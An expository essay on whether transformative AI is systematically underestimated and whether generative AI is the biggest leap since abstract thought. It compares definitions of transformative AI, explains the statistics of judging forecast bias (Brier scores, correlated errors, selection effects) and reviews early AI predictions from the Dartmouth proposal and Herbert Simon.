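# Is Transformative AI Systematically Underestimated, and Is Generative AI the Biggest Leap since Abstract Thought?

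## The two claims and what counts as transformative AI

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content after learning from large collections of it. Chatbots are the most familiar kind. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, writers on the technology have made two large claims about generative AI, often together.

The underestimation claim is that most people underrate how much AI will change the world. The leap claim is that generative AI is the biggest leap since our ancestors began to think abstractly, that is, to use symbols and reason about things that were not in front of them.

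Either of the two claims could be true without the other. The underestimation claim compares what people expect with what will happen, so it could hold for a fairly modest technology that everyone had dismissed. The leap claim could hold even if everybody already believed it, because it compares a technology with the rest of human history. The leap claim, as worded, is about a kind of system that already exists, while the underestimation claim also covers systems that nobody has built yet.

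### How the systems work, and how people measure them

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts text. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) explains it to economists by comparing it to a simpler model they already know, the autoregressive model, which forecasts the next value in a series from the values before it. A language model does the same with words. During training, it goes through an enormous body of text in overlapping windows of, say, thirty tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. When a user types a question, the trained model computes which continuations are probable, picks one and continues from there. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, which is one reason the same question can produce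 different answers.

Newer models also learn by trial and error, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), and some have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In one case, Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to work on the 60-year-old Erdős Problem #1196. The model came up with the main step, and leading mathematicians then checked it.

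Researchers usually track such progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems used to score successive systems. The scores are easy to compare but can mislead. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, gives the usual warnings that companies can tune a model to a particular test or publish only their best results, and that success on tidy test problems may not carry over to messy work. The choice of test matters too. The Nautilus article on Price's success also describes a new test of abstraction and prediction, from a team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London, on which some newer language models scored lower than older ones.

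Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. Zenil told Nautilus that the common definitions lack wide acceptance, and that some people count AGI as a form of superintelligence, a word others keep for machines that outdo every human. OpenAI has claimed that the AGI era has begun, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* asks whether the company's GPT-6 Astra model has demonstrated general intelligence. Two forecasters who both name 2030 as the year of AGI may therefore be predicting different events, and a reader has to look up which test each had in mind.

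Some of the most closely watched forecasts come from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. Domain experts know the subject but may have no forecasting record. A 2022 tournament asked 169 people from both groups to forecast long-term risks to humanity, and it included some short-term questions about AI benchmarks. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on those 38. Subject knowledge therefore gave no general advantage, but the overall result combines questions about weapons, energy and AI, so it could hide a gap on the AI questions.

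### Who makes the claims, and who disputes them

The political scientist Yascha Mounk makes the underestimation claim unusually bluntly in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*. He compares what is happening now, "at a conservative estimate", to the Industrial Revolution and thinks AI's importance is "if anything, underhyped".

The economist Daron Acemoglu takes the opposite view. He expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years, an average of less than about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast his estimate with predictions of world growth above 30% a year. If Acemoglu is right, the enthusiasts are overestimating AI's effect. Potlogea and Ho see no sign that the two camps are converging.

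Askitas thinks the public both overestimates what language models are, because fluent prose looks like thought, and underestimates or misjudges their effects on institutions, habits and jobs.

The leap claim circulates in several forms, mostly looser than the one above. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has called AI "more profound than fire or electricity". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) quote this remark at the start of *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and later ask what it means. An opinion column in the Davis Vanguard, *A Short History and Long Future for Human Beings* (2026), comes closer to the wording above. The columnist places a cognitive leap in southern Africa about 100,000 years ago, on the evidence of geometric designs and ochre, and writes that the human reign "as symbolic creatures" has ended because AI surpasses us at symbolic thought.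 The columnist is unhappy about this and hopes for an awakening of human insight instead. The same column dates the domestication of fire to about a million years ago. On that dating, Pichai's remark, taken literally, is a bigger claim than the leap claim, since it reaches back to before abstract thought.

Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, make a related but more academic claim. They call AI a fourth "decentering" revolution, after Copernicus moved humans from the centre of the universe, Darwin moved them from the pinnacle of life, and Freud moved the conscious self from command of the mind. AI, they argue, now upsets the belief that human intelligence is unrivalled. They judge AI by its effect on human self-understanding rather than on economic output, and they expressly avoid claiming any broad "cognitive superiority" for machines.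 One can therefore accept their whole argument and still doubt that generative AI is a bigger leap than farming or writing.

Critics of the leap claim tend to start from how the systems work. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do, and Askitas calls language models "highly scalable statistical mirrors". These objections directly challenge the leap claim if it means a leap in thought. They matter much less if it means a leap in what gets done in the world, and even Askitas expects the effects to go well beyond the models' mechanical limitations.

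### Ability, timing and consequences

Someone who underrates AI may underestimate what AI systems can do, how soon they will do it, or how much they will affect output, jobs, science and society. A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI will be able to do by a given date, and an impact forecast is a prediction of its consequences by a given date. People often mix these up. When the Centre for Future Generations asked colleagues and experts in the EU what they meant by "AI hype", some talked about inflated company valuations, others about how soon new abilities would arrive, and others about what those abilities would imply.

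Someone can underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about its consequences. A columnist might have written, the week ChatGPT came out, that chatbots would stay too incompetent for real work in translation or programming, and that most offices would therefore look much the same a few years later. Mounk regards the first prediction as plainly wrong, and anyone who has used a current model will probably agree. Yet he concedes that, when he wrote his essay, the wholesale disruption of white-collar work was "so far conspicuous by its absence", as were the promised productivity gains, so the columnist's second prediction would have been right up to then.

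The columnist was right, but for a bad reason. Offices changed slowly even as the models became competent, and Mounk attributes the delay to the time that organisations and regulated professions need to adapt. He expects the delay to end. An impact forecast therefore needs a date, because the columnist may be right that "little will change by 2025" and still be wrong that "little will ever change". The observers who in 2022 predicted immediate ruin for white-collar workers made the opposite error. They took the models seriously but were wrong about the consequences, or at least expected them much too early.

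Some economists go further and doubt that better machines will necessarily ever bring much faster growth. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* includes the argument that limits elsewhere in the economy could restrain growth and leave people plenty of paid work, "no matter how sophisticated technology gets". Someone who believes this could correctly predict AI's results on every benchmark and still expect a fairly ordinary economy.

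The general public seems to hold such mixed views already. In a 2024 Ipsos survey summarised by the Centre for Future Generations, 66% of respondents across 32 countries thought AI would dramatically affect their lives within three to five years. Only 36% thought it would boost the economy, and 31% thought it would improve the job market. It is hard to say whether these people underrate AI. The first answer suggests that most expect it to matter, but those who don't expect economic benefits may expect either harm or little effect.

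### What "transformative" means

To claim that people underrate how much AI will change the world, we need a way to measure that change. The usual one goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Karnofsky roughly defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He chose those revolutions because he believed they had permanently changed the nature of civilization.

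Karnofsky knew that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a second, more detailed definition. An AI system meets it if any one of these holds:

- The system could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that ends up as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- The system could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages.
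- The system is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky points out that neither definition strictly implies the other. The job test and the science test are about what AI systems can do, while the original definition is about their consequences, and a society could have systems that pass the tests but forbid their use. He thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the original one. This is a forecast that sceptics of rapid growth reject.

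Karnofsky's science test sets a high bar by requiring AI to work "unaided." In November 2026, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that over ten days AI systems had helped produce, among other results, a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. This is a trade outlet's account, and a result this large needs confirmation from mathematicians. Even in this account, human researchers set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results, so the systems it describes were highly capable assistants that had not met Karnofsky's test.

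His definition is also less strict than that of AGI in one respect, because a system could lack many human abilities and still qualify if it were good enough in a few important fields. His example was AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Readers have tended to take "transformative" to mean a smaller change than the definition describes. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because so many conference speakers had promised a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution is far larger than anything else on the chart,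 including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone dealt with the ambiguity by dividing "transformative" into levels. All of them involve what they call practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available. Their example is electricity, because an attempt to get rid of it now would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

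*Narrowly transformative AI* could bring such change mainly in one domain, like warfare or education. *Transformative AI*, the middle level, could bring it to most important aspects of life and society, and a sign of this would be a rise in productivity across the economy. *Radically transformative AI* could also change the basic measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that had seemed irreversible, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

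The middle level is based on the concept of a general-purpose technology, which comes from economic history. Such a technology starts with much room for improvement, comes into wide use for many purposes, and leads to further inventions and changes elsewhere. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's list includes steam power, factories, railways, electricity, the internal combustion engine, mass production, the computer and the internet. Economists abbreviate the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the "GPT" in the names of OpenAI's models.

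Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the top level in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's classification, but they use the same term for the level below, which is comparable to electricity. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be transformative while picturing changes of very different size. The underestimation claim is boldest in Karnofsky's sense, and from here on "transformative AI" has that sense unless otherwise noted.

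A third approach defines transformative AI by economic growth. Ajeya Cotra used the term for AI that drives gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, to grow at roughly 20–30% a year. Her colleague Tom Davidson, who quotes her, asked in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) whether the world economy could come to grow at 30% a year, ten times the rate of about 3% since 1900. In the full report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, growth above 30% is the definition of "explosive growth", not of transformative AI.

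It takes a little arithmetic to see how strange such rates are. An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles after

ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years.

An economy growing at 2% a year, roughly the rate at which US income per head has grown for 150 years, doubles in 35 years (0.693 ÷ 0.0198). At 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years (0.693 ÷ 0.262). After a decade, the economy is 22% larger at the 2% rate and nearly fourteen times its original size at the 30% rate.

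The choice of 30%, rather than 10% or 50%, rests partly on the historical record that Open Philanthropy published with Davidson's analysis. World economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Another tenfold increase gives 30%. The figure roughly translates "another industrial revolution" into a growth rate, and it depends on shaky estimates of what the world produced in ancient times.

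The threshold also excludes forecasts that most economists would find extreme. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. At those rates, an economy doubles every five to seven years. Such growth would be several times the roughly 2% a year that US income per head has averaged since 1870, but still below both Cotra's range and Davidson's threshold.

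### Electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet

The table applies the definitions to technologies whose effects are already known, which makes the definitions easier to judge. It adds a definition from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who wrote in 2018 of AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". The Centre for Future Generations uses this broader sense. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify electricity and nuclear weapons themselves. The entry for the internet is inferred from its place on their list of general-purpose technologies, and the remaining entries come from applying each definition to the historical record.

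| Technology | As big as the agricultural or industrial revolution (Karnofsky) | Radical change in welfare, wealth or power (Dafoe) | Level (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) | World growth of 20–30% a year or more (Cotra, Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No, taken alone | Yes | Middle | No |
| Nuclear weapons | No, so far | Yes, in power | Narrow | No |
| The internet | No | Arguable | Middle | No |

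Whether electricity counts as transformative depends on how large a change the definition requires. Electricity altered nearly every part of daily life, so it surely qualifies under Dafoe's wording. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that neither electricity nor the combustion engine changed civilization as fundamentally as farming did, or shifted measures of well-being as much as the industrial revolution did. One could object that electricity was part of the industrial revolution. That objection has some force if the term covers the whole shift to lasting growth, as theirs does, which is why the table includes the qualifier "taken alone".

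Electricity hardly registers if we judge it by its effect on growth. US income per head has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, with no acceleration when electric power or the internet arrived. This doesn't prove that they contributed little. Growth might have faded without them, since the number of researchers has had to rise exponentially over the past 80 years just to keep it steady. But a technology can remake daily life without the growth rate rising, so the usefulness of chatbots is weak evidence of a coming growth explosion.

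The definitions disagree most about nuclear weapons, which have few economic uses and are not considered a general-purpose technology, but which permanently changed relations between the great powers. They are transformative if the measure is power, but not if it is economic output. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrow label for them is also questionable. The two define their levels by *potential* impact, but classify the bomb by its effects so far. A full nuclear war could reverse trends that had seemed irreversible, which is part of their description of the top level. The same choice arises with AI, and someone who weighs the worst case will rank it higher than someone who weighs the record to date, even if they agree on every fact.

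The internet is the hardest to place. Mounk thinks it undeniable that digital technology has "fundamentally transformed" the world economy, and few would disagree in the ordinary sense of those words. But on Muehlhauser's chart, the third industrial revolution, which computers brought, falls far short of the original. Whether the internet belongs at the middle level depends on that rise in productivity across the economy, which is hard to judge early because general-purpose technologies often raise productivity only after many complementary inventions have caught up. It would have been too early to judge the internet in 1995, and the same may be true of generative AI today.

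The industrial revolution fails the 30% test because it raised world growth to about 3%, so the threshold works only as a multiple of the present rate. A growth test can also miss changes that Karnofsky meant to include. If a government used AI to make its own overthrow impossible, the change could be as significant as the agricultural revolution even if the economy stagnated.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has ever reached their top level alone. Farming and industry each drew on a cluster of inventions, though the domestication of plants may have started the first and steam power the second. They suggest that AI might be unusual because it is less a single invention than a method that yields many, from language processing to robotics. This leaves some doubt about whether the leap claim should be judged on today's chatbots and image generators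 or on everything the same method may eventually produce.

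## What it takes to show a systematic error in forecasts

The claim that AI is systematically underestimated means that errors lean toward underestimation across many independent forecasts, rather than averaging out as random errors do. A collection of forecasts that underrated AI does not establish this, because someone else could just as easily collect forecasts that overrated it. Each part of the definition is hard to apply in practice, especially the requirement that the forecasts be independent.

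### Scoring a forecast

The signed error of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome. If someone predicts that AI will score 40% on a benchmark by the end of the year and the best system scores 55%, the signed error is −15 percentage points. Someone who predicted 70% has an error of +15. The average size of these two errors is 15 points, but their signed average is zero because one forecast was too low by the same amount that the other was too high. With dates, the meaning of the sign reverses. A forecast of 2030 for something that happens in 2027 has an error of +3 years, which means the forecaster underestimated the speed of progress.

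Many forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome cannot prove a "30% chance" right or wrong. Analysts can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

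The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, class it as a proper score, which means that forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of language models as forecasters, a community of human forecasters scored 0.084 and the best model scored 0.161.

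However, the Brier score doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. Suppose there are ten questions about whether AI will pass some test by December, and AI passes four of the tests. Ana gave every question 20%, so her score is (4 × 0.8² + 6 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.28. Ben gave every question 60%, so his score is (4 × 0.4² + 6 × 0.6²) ÷ 10, which is also 0.28. Ana's forecasts were 20 points below the actual pass rate of 40%, and Ben's were 20 points above it. A poor Brier score on AI questions is therefore not evidence that forecasters underestimated AI.

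### Eight out of ten

For quantities such as a benchmark score, forecasters often state a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated forecaster's medians about half the time.

Suppose at least eight of ten outcomes land above the forecast medians. Ten independent coin tosses can fall in 1,024 equally likely ways, of which 45 have exactly eight heads, 10 have nine and 1 has ten. The chance of eight or more heads is therefore 56 ÷ 1,024, or about 5.5%, which is grounds for suspicion but little more. An analyst who would have been just as interested in eight outcomes *below* the medians should double the figure to 11%. Among twenty calibrated forecasters, about one will have at least eight outcomes above the medians by luck, so picking out the forecaster who was most often too low proves little.

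Adding questions quickly makes a systematic error easier to show. Sixteen out of twenty is the same proportion as eight out of ten, but if the outcomes are independent, calibrated forecasters would get sixteen or more only about 0.6% of the time.

### Why twenty questions can count as one

Forecasting questions about AI are rarely independent, because one unexpectedly good model can exceed the forecasts for mathematics, coding and science at once. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish in 1965.

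Suppose that n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and that every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the average error is then the variance of a single error multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. With independent errors the multiplier would be just 1 ÷ n. The n forecasts therefore carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

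For 20 benchmark questions with r = 0.8, this gives an effective number of 20 ÷ 16.2, or about 1.2. Adding more questions hardly raises it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which applies the formula to language models that grade other models' answers, shows that the effective number can never exceed 1/r, however large n is.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Effective number, 20 questions | Effective number, 100 questions | Ceiling (1/r) |
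|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.56 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.73 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Most of the coin-toss reasoning fails when errors are correlated. If errors follow a normal distribution and the correlation r between any two is 0.8, eight or more of ten outcomes will land above a perfectly calibrated forecaster's medians about 37% of the time, compared with 5.5% if the errors were independent.

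It is harder to say how large r is for AI questions. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. Benchmarks from different fields correlated almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same field (0.79). *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an average of 0.73 from a study of 591 models on twelve tests, while *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a lower average of 0.56.

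But these are correlations between the *scores* of different models, and the formula requires correlations between forecasting *errors*. Epoch AI cautions that using data from a long period raises the correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A forecaster who expected steady improvement has already allowed for much of that, so the remaining errors may be less correlated. The figure of 1.2 is therefore an illustration of how bad the problem can get, not a measurement.

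One forecaster's account of his own mistakes suggests that the surprises are related. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviews predictions he made from March 2025 on and finds many of them too slow. He says a big reason is that he could not tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Because this single misjudgement made his forecasts too low on several subjects, the errors are closer to one observation than to several. A slowdown could have made most of the same forecasts too high.

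Forecasters also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different language models. By the formula, three models with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones (the paper puts it at 1.3). People who talk to each other have a similar problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites evidence that social influence makes estimates converge without making them more accurate. If a thousand AI researchers all give a date that proves too late, that counts as far fewer than a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

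### The trouble with percentage points

Benchmark scores are usually percentages, but measuring forecast errors in percentage points is misleading when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal *ratios*. Todd admits that he did not fully appreciate why. On such a scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time will badly underestimate the next rise.

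The choice of scale can reverse the direction of an average error. Suppose a forecaster predicts 4% on one benchmark and 50% on another, and the results are 2% and 60%. The errors are +2 and −10 percentage points, so the forecasts were too low on average. In ratios, the first forecast was twice the result and the second was only a sixth below it, so the forecasts were too high on average.

A log scale is also flawed because it makes the step from 90% to 95% look tiny, even though that step halves the failure rate. For this reason, statisticians often use the logit, which is the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On the logit scale, going from 90% to 95% is about as big a step as going from 2% to 4%.

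Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score instead of using raw percentages, and infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results. Epoch AI notes that the index's values do not rise in proportion to accuracy. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the index's intervals, as they do for IQ, so equal steps on it need not be equal gains in ability.

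I don't think any choice of scale is neutral, but counting the outcomes above and below the forecast median doesn't require one. An outcome that is above the forecast in percentage points is also above it on a log scale, a logit scale or any other scale that keeps the order of the scores. The count can therefore show that forecasters were too low, but to say by how much, or to average across benchmarks, an analyst has to pick a scale and defend it.

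### Questions that lean towards one answer

Designers build benchmarks to be hard yet within reach, because a test cannot rank systems if they all score zero for years or all pass. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated once it no longer reliably separates the best systems. *One Capability or Many?* reports that nearly half of the sixty benchmarks in one 2026 analysis were saturated, and that older benchmarks were saturated more often.

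Questions about current benchmarks therefore mostly cover tasks on which progress is likely soon. A forecaster who judged AI accurately across all human work could still look too pessimistic on this sample. The forecaster would still be partly at fault, having known what kind of question it was and been able to allow for it. But because the sample is skewed, errors on benchmarks are weak evidence of errors about AI in general, and even weaker evidence of errors about its effects on the economy.

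Judging forecasts only by striking events causes a more serious distortion, which Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated outcomes with a predictable part and an unpredictable part. An honest forecaster reported the predictable part, while an "extremist" always added 2.5 to it. Over 10,000 cases, the honest forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the honest forecaster.

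Listing the most startling AI advances of recent years and then asking who predicted them is an example of this second comparison. It will make the forecasters who most readily predict dramatic advances look skilled, whether or not they were. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by what happened is enough to create a bias. Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting by the forecast instead. An analyst would take every event to which people gave a 10% chance, including the forgotten ones that never happened, and count how many occurred.

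The same distortion affects forecasts of dates. Imagine a large number of possible discoveries, each equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years. The correct median forecast for each is five years. After three years, a researcher checks the forecasts for the discoveries that have already arrived. These took one and a half years on average, so even though the forecaster made no mistake, every one of these forecasts looks too late, by an average of three and a half years.

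### AI models that dated discoveries too late

This matters for *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026), which seems at first to document a strong bias. The study collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, mostly from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* and from lists of prominent AI papers. It turned them into questions for six language models and tested each model on advances that became public after its training data ended.

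When asked for the month and year in which an advance would appear, all six models gave dates that were too late on average. The mean signed error ranged from 4.9 months for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 to 35.9 months for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The more recent GPT-5.4 was late by an average of 9.5 months. It predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid receptors that appeared in December 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' errors are systematic rather than random.

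Every dated advance in the sample had already happened, though, as in the imaginary case of the ten-year discoveries. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so the advances new to it all fell within a window of about seven months. A guess inside that window could be at most a few months too early, while a later guess could be years too late. The sample leaves out advances that seemed just as likely in 2025 but still have not happened, and for those a guess inside the window would have been too early.

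Wu and colleagues also compare the models with a simple rule that always answers with the average date of the advances in the test. On a scale where 1 means naming the exact month every time, the rule scored 0.857 on GPT-5.4's questions and GPT-5.4 scored 0.270. They interpret this as a sign that the models default to certain dates. But the rule relies on the window from which the researchers drew the advances, which no forecaster could have known, and it scored high largely because that window was narrow.

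Selection doesn't explain all of the error. LLaMA 3.3 and GPT-4o both had training data that ended before the first advance, so they were tested on the same set of advances, yet their average errors differ by 31 months. At least one of them must have been badly off. The yes-or-no questions are better evidence of the direction of error, because the researchers altered some of the claims so that "no" was the right answer. The models didn't share a lean on these questions, as GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.3 tended to say yes and most of the others tended to say no.

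Wu and colleagues did ask one question about the future, which was when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark for AI systems that operate a computer, would reach 83%. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6%. A system reached 83% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. Even this example is biased toward showing that forecasts are too late, because such a question can be settled within weeks only if the event comes early.

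The study is good evidence that language models forecast science poorly, but weak evidence that they lean towards "too late", and it can't be used to estimate how large such a lean would be. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test reflects how they selected the events. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend fixing tests of this kind by using only questions where the evaluator could by now have confirmed *any* of the possible answers. They illustrate the danger with a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who knows that an evaluator scored the question in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no.

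### Forecasts with no outcome, measured with a changing ruler

Forecasts of AGI attract the most attention, but they cannot be scored yet because AGI has not occurred. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) reviews the field for the American research organisation RAND. (Language models wrote most of the draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The review notes that AGI is a one-time event, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. A good record on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will pass 90% on a benchmark by next year, may not carry over to a vague question decades away. There are no data to show whether AI researchers or superforecasters deserve more weight on AGI.

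The forecasts themselves have changed. In the most recent large survey in the review, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. This shows only that the researchers changed their minds, not that the older forecast was too late. If such machines arrive in 2070, the older forecast will have been more accurate.

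Sarma and colleagues think the shift is stronger evidence because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved the same way. They also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Forecasts with correlated errors count as fewer independent forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Forecasts can also influence what they predict, since a belief that AGI is near attracts money and talent that may bring it nearer.

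Forecasts of measurable progress can eventually be checked against outcomes, but the measure may change before then. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 to relate the computing power used in training to the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Only seven of the 62 systems had both figures. Developers had not disclosed enough to estimate the training compute of 19 of the 27 closed systems, and METR had measured none of the 35 systems whose weights are public.

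Costa also compared two versions of METR's measure on seven systems with results on both. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.6. If someone had correctly predicted an eightfold rise on the old version, the new version would show roughly a twelvefold rise, and the forecaster would seem to have underrated AI even though only the measure had changed. Seven systems are too few to estimate the conversion precisely, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to detect a 10% departure from a simple shift.

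There are also few measures. Of the 71 quantitative findings in the audit, 52 came from this one METR programme, so a flaw in its tasks would affect most of the evidence. Costa chose the 62 systems himself and does not claim that they represent the whole field, so the percentages describe only his sample, but the general difficulty doesn't depend on the exact figures.

### Conditions for a fair test

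A fair test of the underestimation claim would have to meet these conditions:

- **Exact targets.** Each forecast gives a probability or a median for a dated outcome. For a benchmark, the question names the version and says what tools and how much computing power the system may use.
- **Questions fixed in advance.** The organisers write the questions before anyone knows the answers, include developments that may well not happen, and score all of them on closing dates set at the start.
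- **Forecasters fixed in advance.** The test scores everyone who took part, or a group chosen beforehand, so that nobody can pick out the most embarrassing record later.
- **Separate sources of surprise.** The questions cover different fields and, above all, different years. The analyst estimates how strongly the errors correlate and reports the effective number as well as the raw count.
- **A scale chosen beforehand.** The analyst gives the share of outcomes above the median as well as any average error, and does not switch scales after seeing the results.
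- **Separate scores for abilities and effects.** A capability forecast that proved too low does not count as an impact forecast that proved too low.

Forecasting tournaments come closest to this, because their organisers write the questions and recruit the forecasters beforehand. Their main weakness is that they provide few independent sources of surprise, since most of their resolved AI questions cover the same few years and often the same few models.

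## Early forecasts, from the 1950s to 2020

Hardly any early forecast of AI would pass such a test. Researchers made their predictions in talks, essays and magazine interviews, usually without a probability and often without a clear date. Nobody listed the forecasts before the outcomes were known, and people remember the ones that make a good story. Sceptics cite those few as proof that the field always promises too much, so it matters what the forecasters actually said.

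### What the founders predicted

Artificial intelligence got its name from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a workshop at Dartmouth College. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if a well-chosen group of scientists worked together for a summer. The workshop took place in 1956 and launched the field, but computers needed another half-century or more to use language well. Their forecast is too vague to score strictly, since almost any progress could count as a significant advance. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) use Dartmouth as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and conclude that experts are generally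 overconfident.

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon was more definite, saying in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion". IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had forecast.

In his other famous prediction, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". No machine of 1980 came close. But Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early predictions, points out that Simon did not expect people to run out of work, though the quotation alone suggests it. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services, and that the division of work between people and machines would depend on economics.

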